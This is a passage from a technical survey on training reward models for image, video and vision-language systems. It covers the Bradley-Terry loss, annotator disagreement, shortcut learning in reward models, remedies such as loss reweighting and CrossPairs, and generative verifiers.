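is lowest at d = log(q/(1 − q)). A 5–4 vote then asks for a margin of 0.22 and a 7–2 vote for 1.25. A 9–0 vote asks for an infinite margin, so the developer has to limit it somehow. This needs several votes per pair and no new parameters. It still doesn't measure how much people care, because nine annotators who all slightly prefer the same image also vote 9–0.

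Liu and colleagues had the same annotators compare pairs of videos and rate each video from 1 to 5, then trained one model on the comparisons and another on the ratings. The model trained on comparisons was more accurate on decided pairs, with 72.6% against 70.2% overall and 73.5% against 65.6% for motion. This was despite ratings seeming to offer more information, since a 5 against a 1 is a bigger difference than a 4 against a 3. Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that annotators can often tell apart two videos that they rate the same.

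Cheng and colleagues infer the strength of each preference from how they built the pair. In 12,000 of their 64,390 pairs, the winner is a real video and the loser a generated one. Another 5,000 match a normal generated video against a blurry one that the generator made in one to four steps. These pairs are easy, and the standard loss keeps rewarding a wider margin on them, which the model can achieve by picking up superficial artefacts. The researchers therefore keep a running average of the margins on hard pairs, μ, and replace an easy pair's margin d with the smaller of d and μ, so the pair has no further effect on training once d passes μ.

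This cap raised accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench from 62.2% to 72.2%, a far bigger change than the tie formula made. It requires a record of which pairs are easy, but no extra votes. Because of the cap, the most obvious preferences don't get the largest margins, so this model's score gaps can't be read as vote shares.

### Scores with a spread

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) replaces each image's score with a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the reward head outputs. The probability that image 1 beats image 2 is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over scores r₁ and r₂ drawn from the two distributions. This adds one output to the reward head and needs no extra labels.

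If the two means are 1.5 apart, the model gives the image with the higher mean an 82% chance of winning when there is no spread, about 75% when each image has a spread of 1, and about 63% when each has a spread of 3. If the label favors the other image, the loss is 1.70 with no spread and about 0.99 with a spread of 3, so a wrong label does less damage. Widening every spread isn't a general solution, because it raises the loss on the pairs the model gets right.

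The spread never changes which image in a pair the model favors, since the image with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of being preferred. On a single pair, a wider spread has the same effect as a smaller gap between the means. The model can distinguish the two only when similar images appear in many comparisons, so a large spread might reflect inconsistent labels or just an unfamiliar kind of image.

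The training data also limits how well the spread can reflect disagreement among annotators. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 votes on most pairs, then trained only on those with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. This removes many of the doubtful labels that the method is meant to handle. They did not apply the filter to pairs from the image generator Midjourney, because those labels come directly from its users' choices.

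*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on text answers, goes further and lets the score have any distribution over a fixed set of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes the probability of each rating from the language model's existing word-producing layer, so it needs no reward head. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

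P(A preferred) = Σₛ P(A has rating s) × P(B has a rating below s)

This is the chance-of-exceeding method from the previous section, but here the researchers use it to train the model. Bradley-Terry is the special case with continuous ratings and the Gumbel errors described earlier. A distribution without a fixed shape can have two peaks, one for people who love an answer and one for people who hate it.

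Preference pairs are enough to train this model. The researchers can also label some answers good, normal or bad, which confines most of a labeled answer's probability to the matching part of the scale. Because these labels indicate absolute quality, they make scores comparable across prompts.

The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four text benchmarks, against 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, but the two have different backbones, so the formula may not explain the gap. The Bradley-Terry model also did better on two of the four benchmarks, including one of human preferences, where it scored 68.3% against 63.9%. Adding the quality labels lowered the 32-billion model's average to 73.9% and raised the 72-billion model's from 73.1% to 73.8%, so the labels' main benefit would have to be the absolute scale.

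### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates for image and video preferences vary widely:

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (images) | 10 | 59.9% on average |
| HPDv3 (images, used for HPSv3) | 9 to 19 | 76.5% on average |
| Qualifying test for HPDv3 annotators | 20 professional artists | 80% |
| Reward Lightning (video) | 5 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 |
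| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 3 | 95.6%, after removing disputed pairs |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. Random labels would give a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, a kappa of 0.68 would mean that two annotators gave the same label about 79% of the time.

High agreement partly reflects how researchers choose and train annotators. Candidate annotators for HPDv3 had to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Cheng and colleagues had their annotators rate 200 pairs, discuss the conflicts and repeat this until agreement stabilised. These steps remove carelessness but also people with different taste, so a reward model trained on the resulting labels may predict the annotators' preferences better than those of other users.

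### One score for people who want different things

Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a mixed group of them need not. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example with two equally large groups. Suppose one group cares about faithfulness to the prompt and the other about beauty, and that they value three images as follows:

| Image | Faithfulness group | Beauty group | Average |
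|---|---|---|---|
| 1, faithful | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2, beautiful | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3, neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the combined vote, image 2 beats image 1 with 50.2%, image 1 beats image 3 with 85.7%, and image 2 beats image 3 with 63.4%, so there is no cycle. If the dataset compares only images 1 and 2, a Bradley-Terry model scores image 2 higher. If the dataset also includes image 3, which is nobody's favourite, and compares all three pairs equally often, the model scores image 1 highest, because image 1 wins 68% of its comparisons on average and image 2 wins 57%.

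The same paper shows how a majority's slight preference can outweigh a minority's strong objection. In its example, everyone values the first response at 0.5. Ninety per cent of people value the second at 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The second response wins 56% of the votes, so it gets the higher score, although its average value is −0.1. The paper makes this argument about direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, but it applies equally to a reward model with the same loss. Averaging the values assumes that one person's −10 and another's 1 are on the same scale, which some would dispute. Even without that assumption, the votes don't record how strongly the minority objects.

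### What binary labels can't reveal

If a pair splits 50–50, a developer would like to know why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Three quite different situations produce the same votes:

| Situation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator changes her answer when asked again | Annotators choose "no preference" if allowed |
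|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each case needs a different response. More votes would help if the labels are merely noisy, while separate scores for separate groups make sense if people firmly disagree. Asking the same annotator twice distinguishes firm disagreement from the other two cases, and a "no preference" option reveals the third case. Saravanan and colleagues define lasting disagreement, τ, as the variance across annotators of each annotator's average preference, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. They prove that τ is twice the difference between the first two columns.

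In the simulations, each pair had 512 ordinary labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeated labels and the same number of labels with an option to abstain. Only the combination reliably identified all three situations. Real datasets have only a handful of votes per pair, which is too few to diagnose individual pairs this way. A developer could still average the two disagreement rates over thousands of pairs, which would need only two annotators per pair and one repeat. The method assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's taste. If annotators remember their first answers and repeat them, random choices will look like firm preferences.

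Repeated labels on a pair show how much people disagree about it, but not which groups they form. For example, suppose half of one population ranks three captions A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so if each person makes one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish them. Full rankings can, because the first population contains only two of the six.

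Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state the general result in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*: when annotators differ and the data is finite and contains only pairwise preferences, the hidden distribution of preferences can't be identified, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit Qin and colleagues with this result, while Saravanan and colleagues credit Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) with the finding about binary feedback.

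Annotator identities can still be useful despite this result. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the second only a third do, so linking two comparisons to the same person would reveal the difference. Rankings of three captions aren't always enough either. Four captions have 24 possible rankings, and different mixtures of them can give identical results for every set of three. Developers then need a further assumption, such as that there are a few types of annotator and each type follows Bradley-Terry.

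A model with several annotator types needs a separate score for each type and an estimate of how common each type is. A standard way to fit it is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the scores. When the model is used, the current user's type must also be inferred.

Asking about each criterion separately is easier. VideoReward outputs separate scores for visual quality, motion and text alignment, so each pair needs three labels. Liu and colleagues read the visual and motion scores at positions before the text prompt, so the prompt can't affect them, and read the text score after it. Compared with reading all three at the end, this raised accuracy on decided pairs from 72.4% to 74.7% for motion but lowered it from 76.3% to 75.7% for visual quality.

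The developer still has to decide how to weight the scores. When Liu and colleagues steered a video generator using only visual and motion quality, its videos beat the unsteered ones 86% of the time on visual quality but only 27% of the time on match to the text, as judged by VideoReward. When they put all the weight on text match, the figures were 61% and 70%. Separate scores let the developer adjust this trade-off, but they don't help when two annotators disagree about what is beautiful.

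## What the model learns about images, and the shortcuts it takes

A preference label records which answer won but not why. In the traffic-light pair, "three" is right because of the arrows on the sign, but the winning answer also includes a reason, while the losing one doesn't. A reward model that scores explained answers above unexplained ones therefore gets this pair right without using the photograph, and the Bradley-Terry loss falls just as far as if the model had used the arrows.

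Researchers call a feature a shortcut, or a spurious correlation, when it separates winners from losers in the training data but isn't what makes an answer good. A reward model comparing two text answers about the same image can rank them by their wording and ignore the image. It can also rank two images generated from the same prompt by their looks and ignore the prompt. For example, Ma and colleagues report that the annotators for HPSv3 weighed aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence in a single choice. An image could therefore be chosen for its looks even if it matched the prompt less well.

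Learning a shortcut also weakens the training signal for learning anything better. Suppose a cue in the wording identifies the preferred response in 90% of pairs, while checking the image would identify it in all of them. A model that has learned only the cue gives a 90% probability to the response the cue favours, so the update strength is 0.1 on pairs where the cue is right and 0.9 on the rest, an average of 0.18. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, it is 0.5. The cue has therefore removed almost two-thirds of the signal for learning to check the image, and a cue that is right 99% of the time would remove 96%. With unlimited training, this simple model would still end up relying on the image, but reward models usually see each pair only one to three times.

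### Ranking answers without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much reward models for text answers depend on the image. They built scalar reward models on the open VLM InternVL2-8B, with a linear head and a frozen vision encoder, and trained each on VLFeedback, POVID (whose rejected answers have injected errors) or RLHF-V, which contains answers that people corrected. The researchers then removed the images from training, from testing or from both. This table gives pairwise accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from the same dataset:

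| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Reward models trained and tested without images were only 1.2 points worse on average. The last row matters more in practice because it covers models trained normally, with images. These models lost 2.8 points when tested without images, so the text was enough for nearly all the pairs they ranked correctly.

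That doesn't prove they learned anything wrong, since text can legitimately show which answer is better if one ignores the question or contradicts itself. But a legitimate cue should also work on other datasets, so Li and colleagues tested each reward model, with images, on the two datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
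| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID was perfect on that dataset but slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size isn't the main reason for the gap, since cutting VLFeedback from about 79,000 training instructions to 3,000 lowered its model's average on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

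Length accounts for part of the problem. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V training pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for short answers works on POVID and fails on RLHF-V. But when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models stayed nearly as accurate, so they must be using other cues as well.

The researchers found a shortcut in POVID, where the injected errors are often descriptive details that the question didn't ask for. The reward models learned to penalize such details. In one example, after the researchers slightly reworded both answers, neither the normal model nor the text-only one scored the chosen answer higher. The perfect score on POVID also fits Pukdee and colleagues' finding that a score can end up measuring which source an answer came from.

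Li and colleagues also used the text-only models to split each unfamiliar test set into pairs they ranked correctly and pairs they didn't. The normal reward models were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group, with gaps from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some of this gap would exist without any shortcut, because the two kinds of model share starting weights and training labels, and both will tend to rank a mislabelled or very hard pair wrongly. Splitting the pairs with a second image-trained model would show how much of the gap to subtract.

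Dividing each image into more pieces gave the model finer detail and slightly raised its accuracy on unfamiliar data, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the gap. Increasing model size didn't solve the problem either, since the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions all did badly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

### Reweighting the pairs

The remedy in *The Devil Is in the Details* is to train a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and multiply the normal model's loss on each pair by

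weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + normal loss)

Suppose the normal model scores both answers equally in each of two pairs, so its loss on each pair is 0.693. In the first pair, the text-only model scores the right answer 3.0 higher than the wrong one, which gives a loss of 0.049 and a weight of 0.07. In the second, it scores the wrong answer 1.5 higher, which gives a loss of 1.701 and a weight of 0.71. The second pair therefore counts about eleven times as much in training. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

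This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. On the smaller versions of InternVL2, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose by between 6 and 7 points. Label noise is a risk because both models misjudge mislabeled pairs. Those pairs therefore keep a weight near a half, far more than easy pairs receive.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-64 selection, and GPT-4o judged the selected answers on three benchmarks. The reweighted model beat the standard one in all nine comparisons. On MM-Vet, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the standard model trained on RLHF-V selected its answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version did.

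### One image, two prompts

A reward model for generated images might instead judge the picture's looks and neglect the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by keeping the image fixed and varying the prompt. Given a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate, the reward model should score "a mug to the left of a plate" higher than "a mug to the right of a plate". The photograph's attractiveness can't affect the comparison, because it is the same for both prompts.

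They made such pairs from five existing benchmarks of visual understanding. They also used the test set of ImageRewardDB, which has ordinary human preferences between images made from one prompt. To score with a VLM that has no reward head, they asked it whether this was a good image of the prompt and took the probability of "Yes". The table shows accuracy in per cent for two reward models and one such VLM:

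| Test | Difference between the prompts | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Same things, arranged differently | 56.8 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe | A detail added | 96.1 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe | A detail replaced | 88.4 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe | Two details swapped | 83.9 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial relation | 51.8 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| WhatsUp | Position | 52.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
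| CV-Bench | Count | 55.6 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | Count | 63.4 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| Average of the above | | 68.5 | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| ImageRewardDB | None (two images) | 65.1 | 66.8 | 56.6 |

HPSv3 scores 10.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ImageRewardDB and 12.9 points lower on visual understanding. Su and colleagues describe HPSv3 as a fine-tuned version of that model, which would mean that preference training caused both changes. However, Ma and colleagues, who made HPSv3, state that they built it on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. The 12.9-point gap therefore combines the effect of training with any existing difference between the two VLMs.

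Su and colleagues obtained better evidence by training their own reward models and comparing performance before and after training. Starting from the VLM Qwen3-2B, they trained the last nine layers of the language model and a linear head on ImageRewardDB. Preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while average visual understanding fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. With SmolVLM2-2.2B, a VLM with a different design, visual understanding fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Both drops were about 7 points, roughly half of what the HPSv3 comparison suggests.

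HPSv3 may also have learned to favor photographs. An image generator that Su and colleagues trained against HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one. HPSv3's training data includes almost 58,000 real photographs, chosen for their high aesthetic scores, alongside images generated from their captions. If annotators usually preferred the photographs, a photographic look would have predicted which image they chose, regardless of the prompt.

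### Attempts to preserve visual understanding

Su and colleagues tried three remedies on Qwen3-2B before changing the data. The first was to train fewer parameters. LoRA with rank 8 preserved slightly more visual understanding than ordinary training but lost some preference accuracy. Rank 2, which restricts the updates more, and training only the last four layers both preserved more visual understanding and lost more preference accuracy. None of these methods came close to the original VLM's visual understanding.

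The second was weight merging, which averages the parameters of the original and trained models:

merged = (1 − λ) × original + λ × trained

Preference accuracy was highest at λ = 1, with no merging. Visual understanding fell below a straight line between its values at the two end points, especially for small λ.

The third was to drop the reward head and train the probability of "Yes" directly. The loss was the same except that the margin became P(Yes) for the preferred image minus P(Yes) for the other. Visual understanding stayed near its original level early in training and declined only mildly after that, but preference accuracy was 2 points lower than with a reward head.

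That 2-point drop in preference accuracy may come from the formula, which uses the difference between two probabilities. That difference is at most 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.313, and the model can't predict a preference more lopsided than 73 to 27. Training therefore keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly instead of concentrating on the difficult ones. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead would remove the cap and show whether training through the VLM's own vocabulary really lowers accuracy.

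### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues' solution is to train on the same kind of pair they test with. A CrossPair consists of one image, a correct prompt and an incorrect one, and it goes through the usual reward head and Bradley-Terry loss.

To see why this helps, split the score of image y under prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = a(y) + m(x, y)

Here a(y) is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures how good it looks regardless of the request, and m(x, y) is what remains. For an ordinary pair the margin is

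a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) + m(x, y⁺) − m(x, y⁻)

If the preferred images are usually prettier, the model can widen this margin by adjusting only a(y), the image's general appeal score. In a CrossPair, both sides have the same image, so a(y) cancels and the margin is m(x⁺, y) − m(x⁻, y).

The researchers made 37,444 CrossPairs from five existing datasets, without new annotation. They swapped the colours or other attributes of two objects, reversed relations such as "above" and "under", and changed counts by one. These made up about 24% of the training data, and ImageRewardDB supplied the rest. The results for Qwen3-2B, in per cent:

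| Test | Original VLM | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Visual understanding, average | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

The average returns almost exactly to its original level with no loss of preference accuracy, though the model's individual abilities have changed. The new model counts much better than the original VLM, but it recovers only about half of the loss on Winoground and does worse on CV-Bench's relations than the model trained without CrossPairs. With SmolVLM2, the recovery was partial, from 69.4% to 73.6%, compared with 76.1% originally.

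On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, colours, positions and counts, the new reward model beat competing reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-N selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. At N = 50, it beat the best competitor by 2.1 points with the generator SD-Turbo (64.5% against 62.4%) and by 2.4 points with FLUX.1-Schnell (78.1% against 75.7%).

CrossPairs probably explain only a small part of the best-of-N gain, because the same model trained without them did only marginally worse, and in some combinations of generator and N it did no worse. They made a much bigger difference in reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the reward model trained without CrossPairs, the generator's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With CrossPairs, it reached 61.5%.

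### Data, reward head or prompt constants

Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes the VLM's visual abilities and that the data is the cause. Their results support the second claim better than the first. Adding CrossPairs while keeping the same backbone, head and loss raised visual understanding by 6.9 points, so neither the head nor the loss prevents good results.

They also checked whether the pairing itself matters, or just the extra visual data. In one version they used the same five datasets as ordinary question-and-answer training for the VLM's word-producing layer, while the reward head still learned from ImageRewardDB. Visual understanding averaged 82.2%, compared with 78.4% without the extra data and 85.3% with CrossPairs. Somewhat more than half of the improvement therefore came from the data in any form, and the rest came from turning it into pairs. (Pairs have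 a built-in advantage here, because the tests are also pairs with one image and two prompts.)

The claim of erosion is harder to establish because the training changed the way of reading out a score as well as the backbone. The original VLM answered a yes-or-no question, while the trained model used a new head that started from random weights. Some of the results suggest that the new head fails to read information that the backbone still has:

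- Earlier checkpoints had worse visual understanding than later ones. If the backbone were steadily forgetting, the early ones should have been best.
- Training the "Yes" probability on the same preference pairs, with no new head, preserved most of the ability.
- Merging worked worst for small λ, where a head fitted to the trained backbone was reading one that was close to the original.

Each has another possible explanation. For example, the capped loss might change the backbone less. Asking the trained backbone the original yes-or-no question would directly test whether it kept the ability. If it still scored about 85%, the problem would be in the head.

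There is a more basic difficulty with the fixed-image test. Ordinary preference pairs leave a free constant c(x) for each prompt, as explained earlier, and this test compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Image of two dogs | Image of three dogs |
|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "Three dogs" | 4.0 | 5.0 |

For each prompt, the correct image scores higher, so the model would choose correctly in best-of-N selection. But for the image of two dogs, "three dogs" scores higher than "two dogs". The model's accuracy is 100% on ordinary pairs and 50% on fixed-image pairs. Subtracting 3 from every score in the second row would raise fixed-image accuracy to 100% without changing what the model has learned about dogs.

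A low score on this test can therefore result from poor vision or just from arbitrary constants. CrossPairs would help in both cases, because they train the model to put different prompts on a common scale. MJ-Bench separates the two explanations, because each of its pairs compares two generated images for the same prompt, so the constants cancel. On its test of faithfulness to the prompt, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%, and from 66.1% to 75.0% for counting. Accuracy also rose by about 7 points for actions, which none of the altered prompts involved. This is the best evidence that CrossPairs improve how the model judges images. Su and colleagues don't report the original VLM's score on this test, so we can't tell whether preference training had damaged that ability.

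CrossPairs also introduce a possible shortcut, because m(x, y) still includes the prompt's constant and a reward model can lower its loss by scoring likely-sounding prompts higher. For example, "a cup under a table" is less plausible than "a cup on a table" before anyone looks at the picture. The tests could contain similar cues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on only the text of CV-Bench, which raised its accuracy on held-out questions by 13.1 points. Su and colleagues didn't train on CV-Bench, so their model may not have learned those cues, but holding the image fixed doesn't rule them out.

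Using two images and two prompts, with each prompt correct for one image, would block both shortcuts. A bias towards one prompt would then help on one image and hurt equally on the other. ColorSwap, one of the five training datasets, is built this way, but it supplied only 2,000 of the CrossPairs.

### Is the Bradley-Terry loss to blame?

Both successful remedies keep the Bradley-Terry loss. One reweights the pairs, and the other adds a new kind of pair. This is good evidence that a model trained with this loss can learn to use the image when the data require it.

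The same problem appears when direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this loss without a reward head. *mDPO* (2024) reports that a VLM trained this way could ignore the image and make an educated guess, or accept a false description of the image in the question. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) keeps DPO's pairwise loss but uses it to compare the model's behaviour with and without the image, so the loss penalises confidence that doesn't depend on the image.

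Reinforcement learning from answer keys involves no preference pairs at all, and it can also reward answers that don't depend on the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) measures how much accuracy a VLM keeps without the image, after correcting for guessing:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

With four options, a hypothetical model that scores 60% with the image and 40% without it keeps 15 of its 35 points above chance, a retention of 43%. On open-ended questions from ViRL39K, a dataset used for this kind of training, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B about half. A reward for the right final answer is the same whether or not the model used the picture. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu and Chen (2026) address this by masking the most informative parts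 of an image, collecting the plausible answers the model still gives, and training against those answers with the full image restored.

Generative reward models have a related weakness, at least on text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the critiques these models write with the reasons human annotators gave. Typically, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and for one 7-billion-parameter model it was 44%. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, because it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. These figures are approximate, because another language model did the matching and a critique can be sound without making the same point as the annotator.

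One remedy was to add a reward for critiques that agreed with human critiques, given only when the verdict was also correct. This produced more accurate reward models than rewarding the verdict alone. The method requires human critiques for at least some of the data, and it can't be used with an ordinary scalar reward model, which doesn't write critiques.

However, writing an explanation doesn't guarantee that a judge uses the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that 14 VLM judges rejected wrong answers about 13 points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Making the judge look at the image first may help more. In *MJ1* (2026), a generative judge records what it sees in the image before it evaluates the candidates, which raised accuracy even without training.

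So the labels look like the larger part of the problem. The Bradley-Terry loss contributes because its gradient shrinks once a shortcut ranks most pairs correctly, but the gradient of the ordinary classification loss also shrinks as predictions improve. These studies lack a direct comparison of the same VLM trained on the same image pairs with and without the Bradley-Terry loss. The three datasets in *The Devil Is in the Details* would suit this comparison well. If a win-or-lose classifier trained on POVID also fell below 50% on RLHF-V, changing the loss would not be enough.

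## How generative verifiers work

A generative verifier keeps the VLM's token-predicting output layer instead of replacing it with a reward head, and outputs its verdict as text. Developers can therefore train it with next-token prediction, the same loss used to train the VLM to generate text. Minimizing this loss makes each token of a reference text more probable given everything before it.

### The probability of "Yes"

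In the simplest form, the verifier takes the image, the question, one answer and a fixed prompt such as "Is this answer correct?" The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token. The training loss is −log P(Yes) for a correct answer and −log P(No) for an incorrect one. A developer who has only preference pairs can label the chosen answer "Yes" and the rejected one "No". This is the win-or-lose classifier described earlier, which discards the information about which answers were compared with each other.

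The computation is very close to that of a scalar reward model. The word-producing layer multiplies the last hidden state h by a separate set of weights for each token, and the results determine the probabilities. Comparing "Yes" with "No" gives

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = (w_Yes − w_No)·h

The right-hand side is a linear reward head. Its weights come from a VLM that can already answer yes-or-no questions, whereas a new reward head usually starts from random weights. Suppose that in the traffic-light question, P(Yes) is 0.9 for "three" and 0.6 for "two", with the remaining probability on "No". The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so both answers are more likely right than wrong according to the verifier, but "three" ranks higher.

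*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) tests this form, called GenRM, on text-only reasoning problems. The study's scalar verifier learned from the same correct and incorrect solutions with a classification loss, so the study doesn't test the Bradley-Terry loss. GenRM did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, which is unsurprising given how similar the two are.

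Because the verifier keeps its word-producing layer, it can also be trained to write correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that this training made it better at checking solutions on every task, although too much of it made the verifier worse.

### Naming the better answer

A pairwise verifier reads the image, the question and both answers, and outputs a token such as "1" or "2". The loss is the negative log probability of the correct label. A Bradley-Terry model computes its margin as w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where neither hidden state contains information about the other answer. The pairwise verifier's single hidden state depends on both answers, so it can find the detail on which they differ and check it against the image. It can also express preference cycles.

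Evidence that reading both answers together helps is mixed. Li and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-OneVision-7B on VL-RewardBench, one trained to score answers separately (pointwise) and one trained to compare them (pairwise). The pointwise version was more accurate overall, 52.9% against 47.4%, and led by 9.1 points on hallucination, but the pairwise version did better on reasoning. On text, *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for reasoning. A pairwise judge that wrote no explanation did worse than a Bradley-Terry model on mathematics and instruction following, though it sometimes did better on helpfulness and harmlessness.

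### Reasoning before the verdict

Either kind of verifier can generate a rationale before its verdict. For a pointwise verifier, the score is then P(Yes | image, question, answer, v), where v is the rationale. In training, the reference text is a rationale followed by the correct verdict.

Zhang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write these rationales for grade-school mathematics. When they asked it to check solutions and kept the rationales that reached the right verdict, the results were poor, because a guess is right half the time. They got better rationales by also showing Gemini a reference solution, which the verifier never saw.

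In one example, a man subscribes to Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution prices the two together at $8 instead of $16. The scalar verifier gave this wrong solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier calculated the correct $16 price in its rationale and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

The average gain was smaller. After training on grade-school problems only, both verifiers selected from Gemini's solutions to harder questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

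| Subject | No selection | Scalar verifier | Verifier with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The paper's abstract reports the last row as an improvement from 37.9% to 53.5%, but most of that comes from having any verifier at all, and written reasoning adds 3.5 points. Reasoning helped much more on two artificial tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, where the verifier that used it nearly matched a perfect one. The training rationales for those tasks contained no mistakes because a program wrote them.

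### Voting over several judgments

A single rationale can go wrong, so Zhang and colleagues sampled K of them and averaged the results:

score = (1/K) × Σᵢ P(Yes | question, answer, vᵢ)

They used K = 32 and called the method majority voting, though it is an average. With a pairwise judge, the usual method is a true vote, in which the answer chosen in most of the K verdicts wins.

If a judge's verdicts on a pair are independent, majority voting improves accuracy when each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. A majority of five is right 84% of the time if each verdict is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Li and colleagues saw both effects on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one judgment to 62.7% with seven. Between one judgment and five, Qwen2-VL-72B lost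 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. Both score below 50% on this benchmark, so voting probably reinforced their errors.

Voting takes a lot of computation. If a rationale takes 200 tokens, scoring eight answers with 32 rationales each means generating 51,200 tokens, while a scalar reward model generates none. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait grows less than the computation. Even one short rationale adds a noticeable delay. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge takes about one second to answer directly and three seconds with a brief explanation.

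On the MATH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions per problem, 6.4 times fewer. But it used 32 rationales for each solution, or 160 per problem, so the total computation may well have been higher.

### VL-GenRM

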